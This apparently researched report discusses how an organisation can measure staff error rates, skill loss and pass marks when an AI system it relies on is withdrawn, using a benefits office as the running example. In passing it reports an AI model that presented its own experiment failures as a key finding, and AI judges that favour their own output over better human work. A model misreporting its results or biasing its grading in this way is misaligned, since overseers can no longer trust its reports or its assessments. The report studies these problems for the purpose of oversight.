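Officers may keep pace with the claims and still get too many of them wrong. The benefits office's 6% limit on errors is harder to check than its other two pass marks, because a timestamp shows when an officer decided a claim but not whether the decision was right. To find an error, somebody has to re-examine the claim, know the right answer beforehand, or wait for the mistake to cause trouble.

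### Ways to find errors

The most direct method is a random audit by reviewers who don't know whether a person or the AI made each decision. The organisers take a random sample of the officers' decisions during the drill and another of the AI's decisions in the fortnight before, then shuffle them together. For each claim, a reviewer works out the right answer from the evidence before looking at the decision. If the AI's decisions weren't included, reviewers would know that officers had decided every claim, and a reviewer who expects tired officers to make mistakes would probably look harder for them.

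Removing names is not enough to hide who decided a claim. The AI's letters may have a recognisable style, and the dates alone would show which decisions came from the drill. The organisers can replace dates with the number of days since the claim arrived, show reviewers only the evidence and the result, and have other people judge the letters.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so two of them should judge some of the same claims independently. If they disagree about 4% of those claims, the office can't conclude much from a gap of one or two percentage points between the officers' and the AI's error rates. The number of claims the office needs to audit depends mostly on how close the result is likely to be to the pass mark.

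A second method is to slip in test claims whose answers the organisers already know. These might be invented, or taken from old cases that an appeals tribunal has settled. They can cover situations that a random sample would probably miss, such as a second claim from the same person under a slightly different name. A planted duplicate would reveal an officer who skipped the duplicate check, which an audit of one claim at a time would not catch. The office has to block payments on test claims and leave the claims out of its backlog figures. It also shouldn't treat the AI's past decisions as known answers, because then it would be measuring how well officers imitate the AI.

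The third method, double handling, has two parties decide the same claim separately. The AI is off during the drill, so the office runs it afterwards on copies of claims that officers have already decided. Suppose it does this for 1,000 claims and the true position, which nobody can see directly, is as follows:

| What happened | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 925 |
| Only the officer was wrong | 45 |
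| Only the AI was wrong | 25 |
| Both made the same mistake | 5 |

The office sees 70 disagreements. If a third person settles them all correctly, the officers appear to have made 45 errors and the AI 25. The true figures are 50 and 30, or 5% and 3%, because double handling can't reveal mistakes that both make. Shared mistakes will be more common if officers learned the job by reading the AI's decisions. The office can find these mistakes before they cause trouble only by auditing some of the claims on which both agree.

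### Severity and the limits of counting

A 5% error rate could mean that the office underpaid many people by a few pounds or that it refused benefits to people with no other income. The office should therefore sort errors by their consequences, using categories it fixes before the drill. Here is one possible breakdown of the same 5% and 3%:

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | AI | Officers |
|---|---|---|
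| Award slightly too high or too low | 8 | 30 |
| Ineligible claimant paid | 7 | 12 |
| Eligible claimant refused | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 50 |

The officers make more errors overall, but they wrongly refuse about half as many people. Whether the office has lost quality depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than the other errors.

Combining the categories into a single score would hide that judgement. Suppose a slightly wrong award counts as 1 point and a payment to an ineligible claimant as 3. If a wrongful refusal also counts as 3, the AI scores 74 and the officers 90, so the AI looks better. If a wrongful refusal counts as 10, the AI scores 179 and the officers 146, so the officers look better. The office should report the categories separately, so that anyone who disagrees with its weights can apply their own.

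Some losses of quality involve no error. An officer may make the right decision but send a letter that the claimant can't understand. Work can also meet most of the criteria set for it and still not be good enough to accept. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, using the criteria it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, a model set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as a key finding about the systems it was studying.

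Officers' work can fail the same way, so reviewers should also answer an overall question, such as whether they would send the letter out unchanged. They could also compare whole pieces of work. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, people judge each AI deliverable against a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test first came out. A benefits office could reverse the comparison by showing reviewers unlabeled letters from an officer and an AI about the same claim and asking which would help the claimant more.

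### AI as a grader

The main danger in having an AI audit all 7,200 decisions is that AI models tend to favour their own work. In Epoch AI's next round of tests, none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch used human graders. If the benefits office instead had the withdrawn model grade its officers' decisions, the model might mark down correct ones because it would have decided those claims differently.

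Detailed grading criteria do not necessarily stop AI judges from favouring AI writing. Researchers at Meta took sections out of published computer science papers and had AI models write replacements. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave a judge a standard grading rubric, it scored the AI-written section higher every time. Meta has since developed rubrics that favour expert writing, but the human evidence that they work consists of 38 judgements, 18 of which the researchers made about their own papers. The bias may be smaller for benefit claims, because applying benefit rules is less subjective than judging prose.

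A more capable grader does not reliably fix the bias either. Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Using a different model from the same family may not help much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

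Hiding who did the work should remove part of the problem, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that authorship labels alone can bias an AI judge in either direction. It won't stop a model from preferring a familiar style or repeating its own misreading of a rule. Some apparent favouritism may also be unreliability, because a model may approve wrong answers from anyone when a question is hard for it.

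An AI can still help choose which decisions people review. After the drill, the office could have a model from another supplier flag suspicious decisions, have reviewers check the flagged ones, and audit a random sample of the rest to see what the model missed. It should first test the model on claims with known answers, including some where an officer was right and the old AI was wrong. An office that can't audit its work without an AI won't be able to check quality in a real withdrawal that covers every AI system it uses.

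### Choosing a baseline

A *baseline* is the performance that the people in a drill are compared against. Suppose the audit puts the officers' error rate at 5%, and old records show an error rate of 7% before the office had any AI.

| Baseline | Error rate | Officers, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI today | 3% | Worse |
| People before the AI | 7% | Better |
| An absolute limit on harm | 6% | Within the limit |

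An office could report only the second row to make the results look good, and a supplier could report only the first to keep its contract.

The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how much the first two baselines can differ. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, the AI decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms.

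If a hospital lost its AI and went back to two radiologists, it would restore the former standard, so by the second baseline it would have lost nothing. But for every 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening would miss about 67 more than it did with the AI. Going back would also mean nearly 80% more reading, because AI support cut the trial's reading workload by about 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis. The 73.8% figure may also be optimistic, because radiologists who have worked with AI for years might do worse than those in the trial.

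The trial does not show how much harm the extra missed cancers would cause. Sánchez points out that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the cancers found would never have made anyone ill.

The current AI's error rate is the right baseline for estimating how many errors a withdrawal would add. Over the 7,200 decisions in the drill, officers with a 5% error rate make 360 errors, while the AI, at 3%, would have made 216. But the AI's error rate is a poor basis for a pass mark, because it can change when the model does. If next year's model gets only 1% of claims wrong, officers who are as good as before will be four percentage points behind it instead of two.

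Comparing staff's current and earlier performance helps to show whether they have lost skill, provided the work is still similar. The rules may have changed since, and claims may have become more complicated. An organisation that has not yet introduced AI can prepare by measuring its staff's errors now and keeping a set of claims for officers to decide again in later years.

An absolute limit is the best basis for a pass mark because it depends on what claimants can bear, not on who does the work. Serious errors should have their own limit. If the office allowed wrongful refusals in at most 1% of decisions, its officers would pass with a rate of 0.8% and its AI would fail with a rate of 1.5%. The office would then have a reason to correct the AI before turning it back on.

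### Performance after automation is removed

Several studies have measured how well people work without automation they are used to. None involved staff returning to a job that AI agents had done alone for years, so they are only a partial guide to what a benefits office should expect.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced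 and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The doctors were experienced. In comments in The Hospitalist, the researchers noted that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

Critics replied that something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution partly because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, which would have helped to separate the effect of workload from that of AI use. Sánchez considers the result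 a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

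| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss might fade after doctors stop using AI, which would be encouraging for a long withdrawal but not for its first weeks.

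The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and their patients were older by then and more often had symptoms. The doctors aimed for only about 100 examinations with the AI, a short exposure compared with years of daily use. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, but improvement from experience over those three years may have hidden a loss.

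Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

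The study was small and had no record of how the same pilots performed before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But it does give the benefits office a reason to test different parts of the job separately. Officers may still enter figures and issue letters quickly but have trouble recognising which rule applies to an unusual household. Easy claims would not reveal this, so the test should include some claims that require judgement.

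When electronic records go down, hospital staff have to go back to paper. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime*, searched 80,381 reports of safety incidents and found 76 that explicitly involved such an outage. Nearly half of the 76 concerned laboratory tests, and many involved mixed-up patients or information that did not reach the right person. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed the backup procedures or had none to follow.

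Those reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted how much work staff did correctly during the outages, and busy staff probably leave many incidents unreported. They do suggest that errors are common where work passes between departments, so an audit of the benefits office should check what the housing department received as well as what the officers decided.

In 2023, the elections department of Mohave County, Arizona, tested hand counting as a possible replacement for its counting machines. Seven workers took three days to count 850 test ballots, and the county found 46 errors, or about one for every 18 ballots. But each ballot contained dozens of contests, so the workers counted well over 99% of the votes correctly. An office that takes work back from an AI system can likewise make its error rate look better or worse by counting errors per decision or per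 entry on a form, so it should choose the unit in advance.

The county's method already included people assigned to watch for mistakes. Sometimes the person reading out the votes named the wrong candidate and the watchers didn't notice. The county listed boredom and fatigue among the causes. A second person checking adds less protection when both people are tired and looking at the same thing together, which is one reason to have the two parties in double handling work separately. County supervisors rejected the hand count that August, after staff estimated it would cost more than $1.1 million.

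### Errors that surface after the drill

Some mistakes cause no visible trouble until long after the AI is back on. An audit at the end of the drill will find many of them, but others depend on information that nobody has yet. The benefits office can estimate how long each kind would take to come to light:

| Error | How it comes to light | Time after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimant refused | The claimant wins an appeal | Up to 4 months |
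| No review date set | Payments continue after entitlement ends | 6 months or more |
| Undeclared income missed | The yearly comparison with tax records | Up to 13 months |

Follow-up has to last as long as the slowest of these routes, unless the office can find the error sooner by checking directly. A database search on the last day of the drill would find the missing review dates, so the office does not need to wait six months for those. The tax records needed to check income don't exist yet, so it would need to follow the drill's decisions for 13 months and treat the drill's error rate as provisional until then. It should mark every decision from the drill in the database, or it won't be able to trace a later appeal or overpayment back to the drill. If it borrowed officers from the appeals team, appeals will take longer and the evidence about wrongful refusals will arrive later.

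Waiting for complaints is not enough to catch errors. Claimants who are overpaid have little reason to report it, some who are wrongly refused give up, and even AccComp's clients took months to notice that anything was wrong.

Breast screening has a well-developed measure of late errors, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that appear after a clear screening result, either before the next appointment or within two years of the last one. The Swedish trial found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Although more than 100,000 women took part, the difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed only that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin set beforehand. A benefits office with 7,200 decisions has little chance of detecting a small change in an error this rare.

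Some problems that appear late are nobody's mistake. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been clear misses and 19 had shown no sign of cancer at the time. The others fell in between. When a claimant wins an appeal with a document that the officer never had, the benefits office should likewise ask a reviewer whether the decision was right on the evidence then available. It should also follow the AI's decisions from the fortnight before the drill for as long as it follows those made during the drill, because some of the AI's decisions will go wrong too.

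The length of follow-up can change the measured error rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms, with records of what happened to the women over the next 39 months. Measured against those records, the first radiologist to read each image had found 43.7% of cancers and the AI found 54.1%. The radiologists' figure is far below the 73.8% in Sweden partly because it describes one reader instead of two. A longer follow-up also includes more cancers that were tiny or absent at the time of screening, and these count as misses. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation states how long it waited.

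### Work that people cannot judge

A reviewer can audit a decision only if they can recognise a good one. If the AI is better at the work than any available reviewer, some of its correct decisions will look like mistakes. In the British study, the AI detected a quarter of the interval cancers. A radiologist auditing the AI's warnings on the day of screening would probably have recorded many of these correct warnings as false alarms. Such an audit would underrate the AI, and therefore the loss from withdrawing it.

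Assuming the AI is right whenever it disagrees with people would be no better. In the review of 46 interval cancers, a different AI rated 27 of the images as intermediate or high risk but marked the wrong place in 11 of them. Counting only the warnings would have credited it with 27 successes instead of 16.

Later events can sometimes show whether a decision was correct when experts can't tell. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and tax records show whether a claimant had undeclared income, regardless of whether a person or the AI raised the suspicion. Reviewers can also check parts of a decision they could not have made themselves, such as whether the documents it relies on exist and support the figures. Outcomes are less useful when the decision prevents people from observing them. If the office refuses a claim because the AI predicts fraud, it may never learn whether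 that claimant would have committed any. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of the refused claims or pay some of them, and it might reasonably be unwilling to do either.

Suppose the benefits office's AI finds organised fraud by comparing thousands of claims at once, and no officer can do this or tell which of its warnings are sound. An audit of individual claims handled during the drill would give the officers a good score even though the fraud went through. To estimate the loss, the office could run the AI on the same claims afterwards and have investigators follow up a sample of its warnings, though this would miss any fraud the AI overlooks. Until the investigators finish, the office should report the officers' error rate on the work it can check and list the loss of fraud detection as unknown.

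## What result should count as a pass

By the end of its drill, the benefits office has times, backlogs and error rates, and a few unknowns, such as the fraud that no officer could look for. Whether it passed depends on the pass marks it set and on how much a single drill can prove.

### Three ways to fix a pass mark

An organisation can set a pass mark at the point where harm becomes intolerable, at a permitted shortfall from a baseline, or at a safe margin before a deadline.

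*Impact Tolerances* (2021), from the Investment Association, the trade body for British investment managers, works through a harm-based pass mark of the kind the FCA requires. It adds a level between inconvenience and intolerable harm, for harm that the firm can put right. In its example, a fictional firm that pays cash out of its funds judges that delayed payments would cause intolerable harm to private clients after three days, because some of them need the money for bills or a house purchase, but that institutions could wait five days. The firm sets a three-day limit for the whole service, since an average of four would leave private clients unprotected for a day.

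Like the absolute limit on errors, a harm-based mark stays the same when the AI improves or the staff get worse. The organisation also doesn't have to estimate how likely the AI is to be withdrawn, which Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that its own history seldom reveals. But it is hard to decide where to set the mark. The fictional firm's statement gives three days as the result of analysis but shows no calculation, and the Investment Association acknowledges that firms may lack the data and have to use substitutes, such as the size of customers' withdrawals. Avoiding intolerable harm is also a low standard for a public service, since the benefits office could meet it while many of its claimants borrowed money to eat.

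A permitted shortfall is easier to measure. The office might require officers to decide at least 90% as many claims as the AI, or to make at most three percentage points more errors. This doesn't require agreement on what counts as harm, and repeating the comparison each year would show whether staff are getting worse. But a percentage doesn't necessarily reflect what happens to claimants. The officers meet a 90% mark every day from day 4 onwards, and their backlog still reaches its limit on day 22. The mark also changes whenever the baseline does.

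A time margin, which nuclear regulators use, requires people to finish with time to spare. At the end of the drill, the benefits office has 12 working days before its backlog reaches the five-day waiting limit, and it needs 10 to train new officers, so its margin is two days. Requiring a margin of five days would warn managers while they could still act, and would leave room for problems that a drill cannot reproduce. However, there is no obvious right size for a margin, and it doesn't measure quality. It also depends on a deadline that is set separately, so if the waiting limit is arbitrary, the margin is too.

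For most functions, it makes sense to base the limit on harm, add a margin where the measure is a time, and use the baseline comparison to spot decline rather than as a condition for passing.

### UK rules on metrics

British financial regulators have written the most developed rules on how to express such limits. Every impact tolerance must include a time limit, and the PRA wants firms to add a volume or a value where it helps. A bank might, for example, set a maximum time for which it will tolerate processing less than a certain percentage of its normal volume. The tolerance covers a single disruption, so a firm cannot excuse a long outage by pointing out that outages are rare.

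The benefits office could combine time and volume by allowing output to stay below 900 decisions a day for no more than three working days. This limit is stricter than its deadline for the first decision, which a single officer could meet. It is still too weak by itself, because 900 decisions a day would not keep up with incoming cases.

A tolerance also has to hold when demand is highest. The FCA tells firms to take account of fluctuations during the day and the year, and to choose a tolerance that suits peak demand. The benefits office held its drill in an ordinary fortnight, with 1,000 claims a day. If 1,200 a day arrive in January and officers work at the same pace, the backlog will pass 4,500 on day 8 rather than day 22. New claims would then face a wait of more than five days, with two days of the ten-day drill still to run. The office can either hold its drill in January or work out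 the January result from its officers' pace in the ordinary fortnight, but it should not report the ordinary fortnight's result as if it applied to the whole year.

Speed and volume count for little if the results are unreliable. The PRA treats a service that runs without sufficient integrity as outside its tolerance, so it expects firms to test for corrupted data as well as outages. A withdrawal drill normally tests only an outage, so the benefits office still needs its separate test with errors planted in a copy of its records.

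The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data, and says that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action. Under the FCA's guidance, which the Investment Association reprints, a firm may resume a degraded service, but this is usually appropriate only when the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair. A hospital laboratory that has lost track of which sample belongs to which patient should not send out results to meet a deadline.

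Suspending benefit decisions would leave people without money, so the office needs an option between carrying on as normal and stopping. Officers might approve clear cases and hold every refusal for a second opinion. A simulation by Gan and Gan suggests that this kind of caution can help. It modelled an organisation that had come to depend on an excellent automated checker. When the checker first failed, reviewers who wrongly queried 5% of sound work caught only 21.5% of errors, while more suspicious reviewers who wrongly queried 20% caught 50.6%. These figures don't come from real reviewers, and the extra queries would slow the work down. A drill plan should therefore state in advance which decisions officers may hold back and for how long. An office that suspends its service under such a plan may have acted well, but it has not taken the function back.

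### Whether measures may be averaged

Suppose the benefits office scores itself on speed, waiting times and accuracy, and passes if the average is high enough. This has some merit, because measures are noisy and it seems petty to fail an otherwise excellent drill because the first decision came ten minutes late. Requiring success on every measure also makes failure by bad luck more likely. If competent staff have a 95% chance of passing each of three independent tests, they pass all three 86% of the time. With eight tests, they pass them all only 66% of the time.

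Good performance on one measure often comes at the expense of another, so an average across measures could pass officers who approved every claim without reading it. A quick decision for one claimant also doesn't compensate another whose claim the office wrongly refused.

Averaging over time can be just as misleading, because it can favour an organisation that copes worse without its automated checker. Gan and Gan compared simulated organisations whose checkers differed in quality. Over a long period that included both normal running and interruptions, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst missed 15%. During the interruptions, when they had to work without their checkers, the first missed 41.3% and the second 23%, because the first had let its people's skills decline.

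An organisation should therefore have to pass every measure on which failure would cause a separate harm. It can keep this list short to limit failures by bad luck. The benefits office has three pass marks, and a separate limit on wrongful refusals would be a reasonable fourth. Other figures, such as how long it took to restore permissions, help explain a result but do not need pass marks. Averaging within a measure is often fine. An error rate, for example, is an average over many decisions, but the office should also check that the rate is not much higher for one group, such as claimants who need an interpreter.

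### The 72-hour proposal

One proposal, written with chemical plants in mind, would require an institution to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. It would also set a target for regaining stable manual control, for example within 30 minutes of switching off the AI. Supporting measures would include the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. When the AI is switched back on, it would at first only give advice while people continued to run the plant.

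The proposal illustrates this with a distillation column that an AI system has helped to run for three years. The AI begins recommending aggressive settings, alarms conflict, and the operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find it could take considerably longer, partly because one junior operator has never run it without the AI. The proposal presents this exercise as hypothetical, so it provides no evidence about how long operators would need.

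The combination of measures is sound because it covers how fast people take over, how long they can continue and how well they work, and it requires a demonstration instead of a written assurance. The numbers are harder to defend. The proposal offers the 30 minutes as an example and does not derive the 72 hours from how quickly harm would grow or how long an AI system might be unavailable. Seventy-two hours is also the fictional investment firm's limit and the suggested time for assembling a file in a proof drill, but the three figures serve different purposes, so none of them justifies the others.

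For a distillation column, the 30 minutes should depend on how long the column can drift before it becomes dangerous or its automatic safety system shuts it down. The longer period should depend on how long the plant might have to manage without AI. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, six times as long as the proposed test.

A 72-hour test would be too short for the benefits office. If the organisers switched off the AI at 9 am on a Monday, the test would end at 9 am on Thursday, the start of day 4, when officers reach their steady pace of 900 decisions a day. The test would cover only the slow start, so it couldn't show whether the officers were able to keep up.

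### How much evidence a drill gives

Suppose reviewers audit 400 of the officers' decisions, chosen at random, and find 20 errors. That is a rate of 5%, which is below the 6% limit, but another random 400 could easily have contained 15 errors or 27. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit the result, runs from about 3% to 7.6%. The true rate could be well below the limit or well above it, so the office has not shown that it met the limit.

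If the measured rate stayed at 5%, the office would need about 1,600 audits to rule out a true rate of 6% or more with 95% confidence. This figure is for a one-sided test, which tests only whether the rate is too high. The office would need about 2,200 audits for an ordinary two-sided 95% interval to lie entirely below 6%.

Even with 1,600 audits, officers who deserve to pass would often fail. If their true error rate is exactly 5%, they will exceed 80 errors by chance nearly half the time. Giving them an 80% chance of passing takes about 3,300 audits, because 5% is so close to 6%. Officers with a measured rate of 3% could pass after about 200 audits, so reducing errors may take less work than proving that the present rate is just good enough.

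Rare, serious errors need large samples too. If an audit of 299 decisions finds no wrongful refusals, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The officers in the drill wrongly refused 0.8% of claims. People with that rate would get through 299 audited claims without a wrongful refusal only about one time in eleven. If three of the 20 errors in the audit of 400 claims were wrongful refusals, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%, so the office could not say it had met a 1% limit either.

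Whole drills are much scarcer than decisions. After a run of successes with no failures, the highest chance of failure that remains plausible is the value of *f* in this equation, where *n* is the number of drills:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

| Successful drills in a row | Chance of failure could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

One success is therefore almost no evidence of how often the office would fail. It does prove that success is possible, and the problems it uncovers are still useful. But an office that holds two drills a year would need almost 30 years to complete 59, by which time the staff, the rules and the AI would all have changed. A weekly surprise alert that tests the early stages of a takeover would produce 59 results in just over a year, though none of them would show how well officers decide claims.

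These calculations rest on assumptions that a real drill may not satisfy:

- **The audit is random and correct.** If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 6.3%.
- **Decisions are independent.** Errors tend to cluster, because an officer who misunderstands a rule will get many claims wrong. Suppose the 400 audits cover ten decisions from each of 40 officers, and differences between officers account for 5% of the variation in errors. If other officers might be on duty next time, the 400 audits are worth only about 276 independent ones.
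- **The drill is a sample of something larger.** The figures above concern how officers would perform in future withdrawals. If the office only wants the error rate among the 7,200 decisions they actually made, about 1,300 audits are enough instead of 1,600.
- **Every drill has the same chance of failure.** A run of announced drills in quiet months shows little about a sudden withdrawal at the busiest time of year.

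### The benefits office's verdict

Besides "pass" and "fail", the office should have a third verdict, "not shown", for measures on which the evidence from a drill is too weak to decide.

| Measure | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Start of day 2 | Start of day 2 | Passed, with no margin |
| Steady output of 900 a day | After 24 working hours | None | Reported only |
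| Age of the last readable record | 4 working hours, so 500 claims to redo | None | Reported only |
| Open claims that officers could continue | 30 of 50 sampled | None | Reported only |
| Wait for a decision | About 3.7 working days for the newest claim on day 10 | Five working days | Passed for ten days, but the backlog reaches its limit on day 22 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 of 400 audited | At most 6% | Not shown |
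| Errors that surface later | Unknown for up to 13 months | Count towards the 6% | Not shown |
| Organised fraud | Nobody could check | None | Unknown |

The office has to meet all three of its pass marks, so its verdict is "not shown". It cannot yet say that its people have taken the function back, even for ten days. If it had required them to keep it up for three months, it would have to predict failure, because the backlog would exceed its limit long before then.

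For a function on which people depend, the office should have to demonstrate that it met the limit. This may seem unfair to the officers, since 5% is below 6% and nobody has shown that they did badly. But if the office passed unless an audit found convincing evidence that its error rate was above 6%, the same 20 errors would have passed, and so would 25 or even 30. Such a rule would reward small audits, because the less the office checks, the less likely it is to find convincing evidence of failure.

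The office can do more to settle the question without another drill, because the officers' decisions are still in the database. Reviewers could audit another 1,200 after the AI is back on. At 20 minutes each, that would take 400 hours, or two weeks for five reviewers. The office should decide in advance how many decisions to audit. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good enough, it will pass too often by luck. Even a good result would remain provisional, because more audits would not remove the uncertainty about errors that surface later.

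The two passes also need attention. Keeping permissions active all year and having more trained staff should help, but the office could not rely on either change without testing it first.

### Why a pass expires

Changes to staff, software or rules can make a drill's result out of date. The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. It also expects firms to update their records of which people and systems each service depends on at least once a year. Skill can decline even when nothing else changes, so the next drill also needs a fixed date.

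Some professions already let a qualification lapse without recent practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the relevant type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Some evidence supports the emphasis on recency. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach.

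Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to published results from 53 studies of unused skills. The loss levels off over time, and its half-life is the time taken to reach half of the eventual loss, rather than half of the skill itself. The fitted half-life is about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. On this curve, benefits officers who decided no claims would suffer about a third of the eventual loss in a month and nearly three-quarters in three months, so almost all of it would have happened before an annual drill. But the curve summarises many different tasks, and nobody has measured it for benefit decisions.

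Other models published in 2026 make bolder claims. Most describe skill as rising with practice and falling with delegation, and several also let people delegate more as their own skill falls behind the AI's. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, write the change in human capability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

where *D* is the share of work that people delegate. The first term is learning, which requires people to do some of the work and is slow for those who have little skill left. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small allowance for relearning from scratch.

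When the model includes an equation for how people choose to delegate, human capability collapses in simulations once the AI reaches about 85% of the best human level, then recovers extremely slowly. Park and colleagues say that present evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the collapse, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. The slow recovery follows largely from the assumption that people with little skill learn slowly. AccComp's accountants, who had outside training, were clearly improving within about two years.

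Even the rates of forgetting rest on disputed data. Park and colleagues calculate one rate from the Polish colonoscopy study by treating the whole fall in detection as lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to that reading, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that surveys comparing heavy and light users of AI at a single moment link heavier use with weaker critical thinking but do not establish that anyone's skill declined.

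The models also differ on how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations, doing 20% of tasks without AI left capability at 0.305 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.159 in the baseline. That is 92% higher, but capability passed 0.5 only when people did 40% of the tasks themselves.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, derive a formula for the share of work in which people must stay involved to keep their skill constant:

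share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate of erosion, φ the rate of learning, and π the chance that the AI fails. The share rises as failures become rarer. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses this formula to calculate a share of 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. A hospital that followed the radiology figure would keep its radiologists involved in nearly all the work it bought the AI to do.

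Those high figures come from assuming that people learn only when the AI sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their learning formula is a simplification and consider others. In one of these, people learn from working alongside a functioning AI, and the required share does not depend on how often it fails. The first assumption also does not fit the benefits office, where officers can practise on real claims with the AI's answer hidden, even if the AI never fails.

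*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how delegating work to AI affects workers' skill. The model is intended to show general patterns rather than to predict actual skill levels. In it, when people delegate more each time the AI outperforms them, two workers who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes, one highly skilled and the other wholly dependent. When the share of delegated work stays fixed, skill settles at a single level. If that is right, a practice quota that managers cannot quietly reduce would protect an office from a cycle of rising delegation and falling skill, but it would not guarantee that skill settled at a high enough level.

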